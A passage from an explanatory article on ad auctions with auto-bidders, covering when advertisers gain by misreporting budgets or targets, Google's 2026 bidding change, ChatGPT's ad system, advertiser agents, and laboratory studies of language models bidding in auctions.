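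The example also relies on each agent using a single multiplier for all queries. In the honest split, an agent that could bid separately on each query would spend $1.47 of advertiser 2's unused $14 on query 1. When there are a few large queries, uniform bidding is only approximately optimal, because the agent may be unable to afford the next query in line but able to afford a smaller one. The shortfall is at most the value of two queries, so it matters little in a large market.

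Alimohammadi and colleagues give a similar example for cost targets. Advertiser 1 would get 40, 30 and 20 sales from three queries, and advertiser 2 would get 10, 13 and 100. Advertiser 2's target is 70 cents per sale. If advertiser 1 reports its true target of 60 cents, one equilibrium gives it only the first query, with 40 sales for $23.80. If it reports 40 cents, it can win the first two queries, with 70 sales for $27.60. As before, the better result is also possible when it reports its true target.

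### Which auctions reward honest limits

Because a market with four queries is very small, Alimohammadi and colleagues also study one with so many queries that each is a negligible part of the total. They prove that neither first-price nor second-price auctions are auto-bidding incentive compatible there, whether advertisers report budgets or cost targets. Kolumbus and Nisan found that first-price auctions reward honesty, and the results differ because the two users in their model each report a single value and compete for identical items.

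In this large market, first-price and second-price auctions lead to the same outcome if agents in the first-price auction can bid differently on each query. Such an agent bids just enough to beat its rival on each query it wants, so it pays the rival's bid, as it would in a second-price auction.

With two advertisers, the outcome depends on the ratio of their multipliers, r = μ₂/μ₁. Advertiser 1 wins each query that is worth at least r times as much to it as to advertiser 2. Let W be the total value to advertiser 2 of the queries that advertiser 1 wins, and L the total value to advertiser 1 of the queries that advertiser 2 wins. Each winner pays the other's bid, so advertiser 1 spends μ₂W and advertiser 2 spends μ₁L. If both spend their whole budgets,

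B₁/B₂ = r × W/L.

When r rises, advertiser 1 wins fewer queries, so W falls and L rises. If W/L falls faster than r rises, a larger budget for advertiser 1 goes with a lower r and more queries, as one would expect. If W/L falls more slowly, which can happen when few queries are near the cut-off, a larger budget can go with a higher r and fewer queries. In such a perverse equilibrium, advertiser 1 might gain by understating its budget. Alimohammadi and colleagues construct values for which this happens, and at one ratio of budgets their market has three equilibria, one of which is perverse. They note that a market with a perverse equilibrium always has a normal one too.

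In this two-advertiser market, cost targets are more vulnerable to lying than budgets are. Any set of values that lets an advertiser gain by lying about a budget also lets an advertiser gain by lying about a target, but the reverse is not always true.

The result extends to every truthful auction that always sells the item, treats bidders symmetrically and is *scale-invariant*, meaning that doubling all the bids doesn't change who wins. This includes auctions that choose the winner partly at random. So although the randomized auctions in the previous section made learning agents bid honestly, a randomized auction wouldn't necessarily make advertisers honest about their budgets.

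A first-price auction becomes auto-bidding incentive compatible if the platform forces every agent to bid uniformly. The only equilibrium is then the one in which every agent uses the highest multiplier that the limits allow. If one advertiser reports a larger budget, the old multipliers are still affordable, so no multiplier falls and some may rise. The other advertisers face prices at least as high as before and can't win new queries, so only the advertiser that reported the larger budget can gain any. An advertiser that reports less than its true budget can therefore only lose queries, and one that reports more risks overspending.

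This rule makes agents bid in a way that isn't best for their advertisers, who may try to get around it. Alimohammadi and colleagues warn that advertisers could do so by splitting their campaigns, which the theorem assumes nobody does. The shop with the $4 budget could put queries A and B in separate campaigns, each with its own limit. One agent would use a multiplier of about $20 and the other about $30, and the shop would win both queries for $3.52 instead of winning only A.

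Honesty can also be optimal without forced uniform bidding if the advertisers' values are closely aligned. Alimohammadi and colleagues give a sufficient condition for two advertisers. They rank the queries by the ratio of advertiser 1's value to advertiser 2's. If this ratio rises at a slowing rate along the ranking and advertiser 2's values never fall, neither advertiser gains by misreporting. Both advertisers then care most about the same queries. The four-query example fails this condition because advertiser 2's values fall from 100 to 1 along the ranking. They conclude that advertisers have little reason to lie when competition is intense for every query. That is plausible for two shops selling the same shoes, but the proof doesn't cover markets with more than two advertisers.

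Another approach is to redesign the agent instead of the auction. Liu and Shen's *Auto-bidding with Budget and ROI Constrained Buyers* proposes an auto-bidding system for second-price auctions and shows that it gives advertisers no reason to misreport their budgets or required returns. However, the paper assumes that advertisers want profit rather than as many sales as possible.

### Choosing a report when several outcomes are possible

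These auctions fail a strict standard, which requires the worst equilibrium that could follow an honest report to be at least as good for the advertiser as the best equilibrium that could follow a lie. Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, argue that an advertiser should judge both reports in the same way, comparing the two worst outcomes if it is risk-averse and the two best if it is optimistic.

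They prove that in second-price auctions neither kind of advertiser gains by understating a cost target. The result holds for any number of advertisers if agents can bid separately on each query, and for two advertisers if agents must bid uniformly. The theorems don't cover budgets, but the four-query example fits the same pattern. A risk-averse advertiser 1 would count on $2.10 whether or not it reported $10, and an optimistic one would hope for $72.10 either way, so neither would have a reason to report $10.

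The proof of the first theorem relies on equilibria in which the winner of a query may bid an unlimited amount. In a second-price auction, this doesn't harm the winner but keeps everyone else out. Real auto-bidders are unlikely to bid this way. The proof for uniform bidding avoids this problem but covers only two advertisers. Neither standard determines whether an advertiser should be honest if it thinks a middling outcome is most likely.

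The same advertiser reports can lead to very different outcomes. *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (Li and Tang, 2022) gives an example with two items, worth $2 and $1 to one advertiser and $1 and $2 to the other. Each agent may spend up to the total value of what it wins. If both use a multiplier of 2, each wins the item it values more. But if one agent uses a multiplier slightly above 2 and the other uses 1, the first wins both items for $3, their total value to it, and the other can't win either item without breaking its limit.

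Li and Tang also simulate a second-price market in which an advertiser lowers its target after the market has reached equilibrium. The advertiser's agent lowers its bids, and two other agents lower theirs in response. A fourth advertiser now pays less, because those bids set its prices, so its agent raises its bids to win more. This makes some items more expensive for one of the two advertisers whose agents had responded with lower bids, and that advertiser gives up part of an item it had been sharing with the first. The first advertiser ends up with more than it had before lowering its target.

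The agents here start from a particular equilibrium and adjust step by step, which differs from comparing best or worst cases. A false target can therefore benefit an advertiser through gradual adjustment, unlike the false budget in the four-query example. But this is one constructed market, and an advertiser would find such a chain of reactions very hard to predict. Li and Tang prove that even finding an approximate equilibrium is computationally hard in general.

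They prefer first-price auctions with uniform bidding, in which each agent bids its advertiser's target times the expected sales. The outcome is unique, and a change in one bid affects only the items it wins or loses, instead of spreading through other advertisers' prices. They suggest this may help explain why Google moved part of AdSense, its service for ads on other companies' websites, from second-price to first-price auctions in 2021.

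### When everyone chooses a budget strategically

Some advertisers have no true budget to report. A shop might value its hundredth sale less than its first, or be willing to spend more if prices are low. It still has to pick a budget, and the best choice depends on what other advertisers pick. Feng, Lucier and Slivkins (2023), in *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World*, ask how much value the market loses when all advertisers choose their budgets strategically.

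In one model, the platform uses first-price auctions with uniform bidding. Suppose two advertisers compete for identical ad views and set only budgets. They split the views in proportion to their budgets. If one sets $1 and the other $9, the second gets 90 percent of the views. To get 99 percent, it would have to set $99, and the price of the whole supply would rise from $10 to $100. An advertiser with most of the views therefore has a reason to limit its budget.

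Feng and colleagues measure efficiency by *liquid welfare*, the total amount advertisers would be willing to pay for what they receive. If each advertiser settles on one budget and nobody gains by changing it, liquid welfare is at least half of the maximum, and no better guarantee is possible. If advertisers choose their budgets at random, or don't know each other's preferences, expected liquid welfare in equilibrium is at least a quarter of the maximum.

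The argument for the first bound starts with an advertiser that gets much less than it would in the best allocation. If prices are low, it could gain by raising its budget, so the market isn't in equilibrium. If prices are high, other advertisers are paying them, and because those advertisers never pay more than they are willing to, the market must be creating substantial value for them.

These guarantees depend on budgets. If advertisers can set only a maximum bid, which in this model is equivalent to a target for the average return, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of advertisers. A budget lets an advertiser compete without risking a very large bill. The guarantees don't mean that advertisers are honest, and a market that achieves only a quarter of its potential value would still perform badly.

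### Targets in practice

There is little direct field evidence on whether advertisers gain by misstating their targets. Li and Tang's paper relies on theory and simulations. However, a change Google made in August 2026 shows how much the best target to report depends on how the auto-bidder uses it.

The change affects campaigns that have a cost or return target but are limited by their budgets. Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies* gives the example of a campaign that has a target CPA of $10 but has been getting sales for $5. After the change, the cost per sale would move towards $10 unless the advertiser lowered the target. According to Google's *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies*, the auction stays the same and budgets still apply. With a budget of $100 a day, a full move from $5 to $10 would therefore cut daily sales from 20 to 10.

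An auto-bidder solving the problem at the start of this section would not do this. With a budget of $100 and a maximum average of $10 per sale, it would choose 20 sales over 10. An advertiser willing to pay up to $10 should now report about $5 to keep its previous results. Google offers a tool that lowers the target to match recent performance. Reporting the lower figure benefits the advertiser even if no rival reacts, unlike the false reports in the theorems.

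Google says the old behaviour was confusing because a campaign could do much better than its target while its budget was small, then get worse when the advertiser raised the budget. The new behaviour is meant to keep the cost per sale steady as the budget changes, which is more useful to an advertiser who plans to expand than to one whose budget is fixed. According to the trade news site PPC Land, an analysis by the marketing firm Measured found that many advertisers had treated the target as a loose ceiling rather than the price they wanted to pay.

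Poulain, in *Google’s Bidding Change Proves Agentic Advertising Has An Agency Problem*, objects that Google now treats a target as a price the advertiser has agreed to pay. Poulain is an executive at an advertising agency, which benefits if advertisers think they need human help. But Google does have a conflict of interest, since it earns more when advertisers spend more. Feng and colleagues cite Mehta and Perlroth, who showed that advertisers may gain by misreporting when a platform can change its auction rules afterwards. Google changed the bidding, not the auction, but advertisers have a similar reason for caution if the meaning of a target can change after they set it.

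The rollout ended on August 27, according to *Google's August 17 Target-Based Bidding Update Finished August 27* (Schwartz, 2026). Early data from the advertising firm smec suggest a large effect. *Budget-limited campaigns lost their 20% ROAS surplus in 3 weeks, smec finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the affected campaigns lost a 20 percent surplus in revenue per unit of ad spending within three weeks. At one British homeware retailer, the price of a click rose from about 17p to 27p in a week. smec also says that rivals whose campaigns weren't directly affected raised their return targets, which would normally make their agents bid less. This would be a real case of advertisers changing the targets they report because other auto-bidders had changed their bids, but before-and-after figures can't rule out seasonal demand or chance.

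## ChatGPT's ad auction and the agents that buy ads

Google's August change altered the meaning of targets that advertisers had already set. Since it began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, OpenAI has instead kept changing what it asks advertisers to specify. They first bought views, but by November they could name an average price per click or per sale and let OpenAI's software bid for them.

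The business grew quickly in the meantime. OpenAI reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (August 31, 2026) that it had tens of thousands of advertisers and was earning ad revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

### From buying views to setting a target

The ads appear below ChatGPT's answers. *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) quotes OpenAI's promise at the launch to put the most relevant advertiser first if several suited a conversation. Advertisers paid per thousand views, a price known as CPM.

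The shop from the earlier examples earns $10 from each click on its ad. A thousand views are worth $100 to it if 1 viewer in 100 clicks, but only $50 if 1 in 200 does. The shop therefore has to predict its click rate to know what views are worth, and it bears the loss if it guesses wrong. If it pays $60 per thousand views, each click costs $6 at the higher click rate and $12 at the lower one, which is more than the click earns.

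On May 5, OpenAI began letting advertisers pay by the click and opened Ads Manager, a self-service site (OpenAI, *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). The shop could now state the most it would pay for a click, and OpenAI took on the risk that nobody would click.

This maximum bid goes into the auction almost directly. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" but gives no formula. Suppose OpenAI multiplies each bid by a relevance weight, much as Google multiplies bids by a quality score. The shop bids $10 with a weight of 1, and a rival bids $8 with a weight of 0.5. The shop wins by 10 points to 4 and pays $4, the bid that would have tied the rival's score. If there is only one ad to sell and the weights don't depend on the bids, bidding $10 is a dominant strategy for the shop.

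That may change if several ads share the space. MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* describes a small test of this format, which also uses a second-price auction. If each advertiser pays just enough to beat the one below it, this is a generalized second-price (GSP) auction, in which advertisers can sometimes do better by not bidding their true value.

In June, OpenAI began to offer campaigns that target people likely to buy something. Advertisers in these campaigns pay for clicks or views, not per sale, according to OpenAI's *Creating campaigns for ChatGPT Ads*. If OpenAI's software predicts that 1 click in 20 will lead to a sale and only 1 in 40 does, the advertiser spends twice as much per sale as predicted.

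In August, OpenAI introduced an auto-bidder called Maximize results. The advertiser provides a budget and a goal, such as clicks, and OpenAI's software chooses the bids. OpenAI's *Maximize Results Bid Strategy* warns that it doesn't guarantee any particular cost per click or sale. OpenAI nevertheless preselected it for eligible new ad groups, which are sets of related ads within a campaign. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads makes automated bidding the default in new ad groups*, points out that advertisers who wanted a firm cap on their bids had to switch to manual bidding in each new group, and that few of them knew what a reasonable price was in such a new market.

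Since November 9, advertisers have been able to set a target CPC or a target CPA. *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT Ads Bidding Options* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's email about the change. For a click campaign, the software tries to get as many clicks as the budget allows while working toward the target average, and it may bid above or below the target in any one auction. Targets replaced maximum bids in new campaigns, and OpenAI plans to retire maximum bids in existing campaigns on January 1, 2027.

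To see how much these reports differ, suppose that on one day the shop can win 10 clicks at $4 each, 10 at $8 and 10 at $12. Rivals' bids set these prices. The shop's budget is $240 unless the table gives another figure. Like the auto-bidder in the previous section, the software buys as many clicks as the limits allow.

| What the shop reports | Clicks won | Total cost | Average cost per click | Shop's profit |
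|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum bid of $10 | 20 | $120 | $6 | $80 |
| Budget of $240 only | 30 | $240 | $8 | $60 |
| Budget of $120 only | 20 | $120 | $6 | $80 |
| Target CPC of $10 | 30 | $240 | $8 | $60 |
| Target CPC of $6 | 20 | $120 | $6 | $80 |

A maximum bid of $10 keeps the shop from buying the $12 clicks, but with a target average of $10 the software buys them too, because the cheap clicks hold the average down. The shop loses $2 on each $12 click. To get the same result as with the maximum bid, the shop has to report a target of $6. The software then bids above the target, at more than $8, to win the middle group, but the average is still $6.

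A shop that wants profit has no obvious "true" target to report. Its $10 value was the right maximum bid whatever its rivals did, but the right target depends on their prices. If the middle group cost $9 a click instead of $8, the best target would be $6.50. OpenAI's email advised advertisers to base their targets on what they had recently been paying, which would give this shop a target of $6. If it entered its old $10 maximum as its target, it would lose a quarter of its profit. Targets make more sense for an advertiser that wants as many customers as possible at an acceptable average cost.

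With a target CPA, the advertiser's sales data are also part of what it reports to the bidder. OpenAI's software learns about sales from code on the shop's website or from data sent by the shop's servers. If the shop passed on only half of its sales, chosen at random, each sale would appear to cost twice as much, and a target of $80 would work like a target of $40. An advertiser can therefore mislead the bidder without changing its target, and faulty tracking code could have the same effect.

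### What the auto-bidding theorems imply here

The table holds prices fixed, but rivals' auto-bidders may respond when the shop changes its report. Alimohammadi and colleagues' theorem implies that OpenAI's use of a second-price rule does not guarantee that advertisers do best by reporting their budgets and targets honestly. However, the theorem shows only that an advertiser can gain by lying for some combinations of advertisers' values. Nobody outside OpenAI has the data to tell whether ChatGPT's advertisers have such values.

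The broader version of the theorem covers truthful auctions that always sell the item and treat bidders symmetrically. ChatGPT's auction may do neither. OpenAI published an account of its ad system in October, which Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reported. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the process works roughly as follows:

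1. The system turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations, and uses them to find possible ads.
2. A language model interprets the conversation and nominates candidates.
3. Separate checks cover eligibility, relevance and likely engagement, while filters apply advertisers' targeting, budgets and pacing.
4. An auction tool decides the placement and the price.
5. A last check can suppress an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late.

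The system can therefore leave a space empty, and the relevance weights may favour some advertisers over others. For these reasons, the broader theorem doesn't cover ChatGPT's auction, but that doesn't make honest reports any safer. The language model in step 2 doesn't set a price, but the winner pays less if the model fails to nominate the strongest rival.

The theorems are even harder to apply without knowing how the bidder works. Liaw and Zhu's more reassuring result about targets covers a market with many advertisers only if agents can bid separately on each query. OpenAI says its software bids above or below the target. An agent that bids separately on each query could do this, but so could one that uses a single multiplier and adjusts it during the day.

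OpenAI's phrase about working toward a target is also ambiguous. The software might keep the average price at or below the target, as the table assumes, or it might aim for the target price itself, as Google's software now does in campaigns limited by their budgets.

### One company as auctioneer and bidder

Bidding one's value in a second-price auction is safe only if the auctioneer charges the real second price. In the earlier example, the shop bid $10 with a weight of 1, the rival bid $8 with a weight of 0.5, and the shop paid $4. If OpenAI raised the rival's weight to 0.9 after seeing the bids, the shop would still win but pay $7.20. The shop would see only that it had paid less than its bid, and the rival would notice nothing because it would lose either way.

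There is no evidence that OpenAI does this, but Google has done something similar. In its August 2024 ruling that Google had illegally monopolised search, a US federal court described a technique called "squashing", which moved the runner-up's score closer to the winner's and so raised the price the winner paid.

In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) call a mechanism *credible* if the auctioneer can't gain by breaking the rules in a way that no bidder would detect. They prove that an auction designed to earn the seller as much as possible can have at most two of three properties: each bidder submits a single sealed bid, the auction is strategy-proof, and it is credible.

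A sealed second-price auction isn't credible, because the auctioneer can invent a higher second bid. A sealed first-price auction is credible, because the winner would notice being charged anything but its own bid, but it forces bidders to bid less than the item is worth to them. An ascending auction, in which the price rises until one bidder is left, is strategy-proof and credible but takes many rounds. The auctioneer could invent a rival to keep the price rising, but it might lose the sale because it doesn't know when the last real bidder will drop out. With the right minimum price, that risk isn't worth taking.

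These safeguards fail if the auctioneer also runs the shop's bidder. In a first-price auction, OpenAI's software would choose the bid that the shop had to pay. In an ascending auction, the software would decide when to drop out, so OpenAI could know exactly how far to push the price. Switching to a credible auction would therefore protect the shop only if it also had some assurance that the software was bidding in the shop's interest.

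Even so, a target may protect the shop better than a maximum bid. *Auctions without Commitment in the Auto-bidding World* (Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) studies a seller that announces its rules but may change them after seeing the bids, for example by raising its minimum prices. In the paper's model, a profit-seeking advertiser that expects this does better by setting a target CPA than by bidding an amount per sale.

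The figures in the table suggest why. If the shop sets a maximum bid of $10, OpenAI could charge it $10 for each of its 20 clicks and raise its bill from $120 to $200. If the shop instead sets a target of $6, that equals the average it already pays. If OpenAI then raised the price of the $4 clicks to $6, the shop could not buy the $8 clicks without exceeding its target, and its bill would fall to $60. OpenAI would gain only if other advertisers paid more than $60 for the 10 clicks the shop gave up.

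This protection works only if the software keeps to the target. The shop can check this in Ads Manager, which shows its clicks, spending and average cost per click. It is much harder for the shop to find out whether software acting in its interest would have won more clicks at the same average cost.

Advertisers have little to compare their results with. *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) found in September that some were paying $3 a click and others $22, and that OpenAI had published no benchmarks to explain the gap. According to *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026), advertisers can't see the search queries that OpenAI's system writes to match ads to conversations, and OpenAI doesn't plan to report results for individual prompts. When an advertiser's costs rise, it can't easily tell whether the cause is competition, a different mix of conversations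 or a change in the software.

The main restraint on OpenAI is probably that advertisers can spend their money elsewhere. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) argues that AI companies must convince both advertisers and users that their ad markets are unbiased for those markets to grow. OpenAI's public assurances have mostly been for users, promising that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers never see conversations. Neither promise covers how the software spends an advertiser's budget.

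### Agents that work for the advertiser

An advertiser that doesn't trust OpenAI's bidder might want to use its own. Many websites let outside software receive a description of each ad space and bid on it in a fraction of a second, but ChatGPT doesn't. In the interview *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, OpenAI's Asad Awan says that partners such as the ad-buying company StackAdapt bring the budgets while OpenAI makes the decisions. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* describes the same arrangement in two deals reported in November. Advertisers use Magnite's and PubMatic's software to set budgets, place bids and upload ads, but OpenAI's system keeps control.

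Awan's explanation is that OpenAI has to match ads to conversations it doesn't share with advertisers. This makes outside bidding difficult, because a bidder that couldn't see a conversation would have little idea what showing an ad in it was worth, and one that could see it might keep a copy.

The Agentic Real-Time Framework, designed by the online advertising standards body IAB Tech Lab, might help. *Explaining agentic AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes how it runs an outside company's code in a sealed container inside the auction system. The code can propose changes to an auction, which the operator may reject, and can communicate only with the operator. In principle, a shop's own bidder could then use a conversation to choose a bid without being able to pass it on. The shop would still have to trust the operator to charge the right price.

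The framework is part of a set of standards that IAB Tech Lab named AAMP (Agentic Advertising Management Protocols) in February 2026. Other parts extend existing standards for direct sales, private deals and real-time bidding so that agents can use them. AAMP also includes a registry of agents, which had ten entries by March 11. IAB Tech Lab checks each entry against identifiers from a privacy framework before approving it. A listing may help a seller find out whom it is dealing with, but it doesn't show whether an agent is loyal to its principal or good at buying ads.

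The competing Ad Context Protocol, launched in October 2025 by Yahoo, PubMatic, Scope3 and three other companies, defines nine tasks that an agent can request from a seller's system. A shop could tell its agent in plain words to reach people planning a kitchen renovation. The agent could then look for suitable ad space, set up a campaign, supply the ads and adjust the campaign as results came in. The tasks deal mostly with what to buy and on what terms, and less with how much to bid in each auction.

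By late 2026, agents still did little ad buying on their own. Rijo uses an OECD scale that runs from systems that only recommend an action to systems that act alone. Nearly all the advertising agents released by August either made recommendations or waited for a person's approval. The ad-technology company Adform, for instance, gave agents 29 functions, all of which only read data. The social network X offered 23, ten of which could change live accounts, but any campaign an agent created started out paused. In October, IBC's *Call my agent* (2026) reported that companies in television advertising were mainly experimenting with agents and using them to make existing work more efficient.

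An agent with these limited powers can still help an advertiser by choosing what to report to the platform's bidder. Suppose the shop tells its own agent that a click is worth $10. The agent tries a target of $6 and gets 20 clicks for $120. It then tries $8 and gets 30 clicks for $240. The 10 extra clicks cost $12 each, more than they are worth, so the agent goes back to $6. Although the shop told its agent the true value of a click, the agent gives OpenAI's bidder a much lower figure. Real prices change from day to day, so the agent would need many such trials to separate the effect of the target from chance.

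The shop then relies on its agent to act in the shop's interest. An agency that charges a percentage of ad spending would earn twice as much from the $240 campaign as from the $120 one. OpenAI also offers its own agent. *ChatGPT Ads*, the index of its help pages for advertisers, lists a plugin that lets ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex create and manage ChatGPT ads, analyse their performance and recommend changes. A shop that asked this agent what target to set would be taking advice on price from the company selling the ads.

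## Language models as bidders in laboratory auctions

A language model that bids for a shop may bid badly even when it is set up to serve the shop's interests. Bad bids are hard to spot in a live ad market, where nobody knows what the best bid would have been. In a laboratory second-price auction, researchers know the best bid in advance, because it equals the bidder's value. They can give a model a value, explain the rules and measure how far its bid is from that value.

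In an early study, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models bid over many rounds in AucArena, and the models strayed substantially from optimal play. More recent results depend heavily on the model. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), two of Meta's models each bid in the same strategy-proof auction 30 times. With Llama 4 Scout, the winning bid was exactly the winner's true value of 90 in every run. With the older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the winning bid matched that value in one run, and winning bids ranged from 75 to 100.

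### Obvious strategy-proofness

People also make mistakes in second-price auctions, and they make fewer in an *ascending clock auction*. The price starts low and rises in small steps. At each step, every bidder stays in or drops out. The last bidder remaining wins and pays the price at which the last rival dropped out. Deciding when to drop out amounts to choosing a bid, so in theory the clock auction and the sealed second-price auction have the same result.

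*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) explains why one is easier than the other. It starts from the first moment at which an honest bidder and a dishonest one would act differently. Honesty is *obviously dominant* if its worst possible result from that moment is at least as good as the best possible result of doing anything else. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if honesty is obviously dominant for every participant.

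Suppose a click is worth $10 to the shop and the clock stands at $6. If the shop leaves now, it gains nothing. If it stays until $10, it could win the click for less than it is worth without risking a loss, so it has no reason to leave. Once the clock reaches $11, the shop can't gain by staying and might lose money.

The sealed auction fails the test because the best outcome of bidding $11 (winning at, say, $4 and making $6) is better for the shop than the worst outcome of bidding $10 (losing and making nothing). This comparison is misleading because a bid of $10 would also have won at $4, but the shop can see this only by comparing the two bids against each possible rival bid. Li proves that a bidder who can't reason case by case in this way can recognise a dominant strategy only if it is obviously dominant.

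Li tested the idea on students, with 18 groups of four playing each format. In the first five rounds, the second-highest bid differed from the second-highest value by an average of $8.04 in the sealed auction and $3.19 in the clock auction. In the next five rounds, the averages were $4.99 and $1.77.

However, the clock auction differs from the sealed auction in several ways at once. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2021), in *Obviousness around the clock*, repeated the experiment and added intermediate formats, including one in which people submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock resolve them. After the first three rounds, watching the clock accounted for about half of the improvement, and learning when rivals dropped out accounted for almost 40 percent. Deciding live at each price, which makes honest bidding an obvious choice in Li's sense, accounted for 12 percent, which was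 not statistically significant. Deciding live did help in the first round, before anyone had seen a result.

### Sealed bids and clocks

Zhu, Shah and Parkes ran the same comparison with language models in *Engineering Simplicity*. Each auction had three bidders, whose values were drawn at random from whole dollar amounts between $0 and $49. The table gives the average difference between a model's bid and its value. For the clock auction, the bid is the price at which the model left.

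| Model | Sealed second-price bid | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

All four models underbid in the sealed auction, and some bids were $10 to $20 away from the value. The clock auction helped every model and almost eliminated Gemma's average error. The clock didn't show when rivals left, so this information, which helped people, can't explain the models' improvement. The models had no earlier results to learn from, so their situation is most like the students' first round.

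Claude's bids averaged only 50 cents below its value because overbids and underbids partly cancelled out. A typical bid was about $2 above or below that value.

Small bidding errors reduce profit only slightly in a second-price auction. Suppose a bidder values the item at $30 and its two rivals bid honestly. An honest bid of $30 earns $3.75 on average. A bid of $25 earns 28 cents less, because it changes the result only when the higher rival bid is between $25 and $30, and the lost profit is then at most $5. A bid of $20 earns 97 cents less than the honest bid, a loss of about a quarter of the expected profit.

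### How the models compare with people

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, by Shah, Zhu and five co-authors, covers five models and seven auction settings. To compare auctions, it divides the average size of errors by the average bid that theory recommends. In a second-price auction with values from $0 to $49, the recommended bid averages $24.50, so an average error of $2.45 scores 10 percent. In a first-price auction with three bidders, the recommended bid is two thirds of the value.

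The next table gives these scores for the five settings in which bidders know their own values. The Claude and Gemini models are the same as in the table above. In the *affiliated* settings, the values share a component, so a bidder with a high value can expect its rivals to have high values too. Bidders learn when others leave in the open clock auction but not in the closed one. A dash means the model produced fewer than ten usable bids.

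| Setting | People | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, independent values | 24.8% | 27.6% | 24.1% | 27.1% | 0.1% | 38.2% |
| Second-price, affiliated values | 9.3% | 10.7% | 9.6% | 8.0% | 1.4% | 53.1% |
| Closed clock, affiliated values | 5.8% | 0.5% | – | 1.3% | – | – |
| Second-price, independent values | 5.6% | 8.7% | 9.7% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 54.9% |
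| Open clock, affiliated values | 3.5% | 0.8% | 5.7% | – | – | – |

Shah and colleagues reconstructed the human figures from averages and frequencies in older publications, so the exact percentages matter less than the order of the settings by difficulty. That order is similar for people and for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The models do worst in the first-price auction, where they have to work out how far below their value to bid, and they do better with a clock than with a sealed bid wherever there is enough data. In eight of the ten pairs among these five settings, the same setting is harder for both GPT-4o and people.

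Models often err in the opposite direction from people. In the second-price auction with independent values, about 92 percent of people's bids that differ from their true value are too high, while 81 percent of GPT-4o's and all of Gemini's are too low. Only Claude tends to overbid there, as people do. A seller who used models to predict what people would pay could therefore expect underbidding where people overbid, even if the models correctly predicted which auction people would find harder.

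GPT-5-mini, the strongest of the five models and the only reasoning model, bid almost exactly as theory recommends in the sealed auctions. The interface of the clock auctions helped the weaker models but was an obstacle for GPT-5-mini. The model stated the right strategy immediately but never completed the price-by-price procedure, so there were no bids to score.

In a separate test, GPT-4o bid in 15 successive auctions and saw the past bids, prices and profits. Its error in the first-price auction was 25.2 percent in both the first five rounds and the last five. In the second-price auction, its error rose from 12.8 to 14.5 percent, a change that could easily be chance. GPT-4o therefore didn't show the gradual learning that makes it profitable to lie to multiplicative-weights agents like Kolumbus and Nisan's. However, its values changed every round, whereas Kolumbus and Nisan's users have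 fixed values.

GPT-4o bid late more often in simulated eBay auctions when the closing time was fixed. The winner made its last bid in the final period in 19 of 30 auctions with a fixed closing time, but in only 2 of 30 when late bids extended the auction. Real buyers also bid late more often on eBay, where the closing time was fixed, than on Amazon's early auction site, where late bids extended the auction.

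### Prompts that help and prompts that hurt

Running a clock auction isn't always practical, so Zhu and colleagues also kept the sealed second-price auction and changed only the instructions. Their *payoff tree* lists what the bidder pays if it wins and if it loses, and explains that the bid determines whether it wins, not how much it pays. A shorter *safety statement* contains only the key fact: "Your bid determines IF you win, not WHAT you pay."

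Before bidding, each model wrote a plan, typically about 70 words long. The table shows the average distance between bid and value for the four older models combined, and how often their plans mentioned the idea in the added text.

| Text added to the instructions | Average error without it | Average error with it | Plans that mention the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff tree | $3.20 | $1.29 | Payment rule: 33% → 33% |
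| Safety statement | $3.20 | $1.95 | Why honesty is safe: 0% → 0% |
| Everyone is rational, and everyone knows it | $3.16 | $2.13 | Rivals' behaviour: 28% → 12% |
| Consider the worst case for each bid | $3.24 | $3.07 | Worst cases: 2% → 43% |
| Consider what rivals will do | $3.16 | $3.93 | Rivals' behaviour: 28% → 43% |
| Consider what rivals expect you to do | $3.16 | $3.87 | Rivals' behaviour: 28% → 51% |
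| Be averse to risk | $3.20 | $4.71 | Risk: 29% → 99% |

Telling the models a useful fact about the rules generally worked better than telling them to think harder. The best bid in this auction doesn't depend on rivals' bids, and models that reasoned about those bids shaded their own more. The prompt about shared rationality was an exception among the prompts about rivals, perhaps because it directs the model to consider whether all rational bidders would settle on one strategy, instead of inviting it to guess their bids.

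These effects are less certain than they look in the table. The effects of the payoff tree and the safety statement are statistically significant when each is tested alone, but narrowly miss significance after a correction for the 20 texts in the study. The harm from thinking about what rivals expect could be due to chance.

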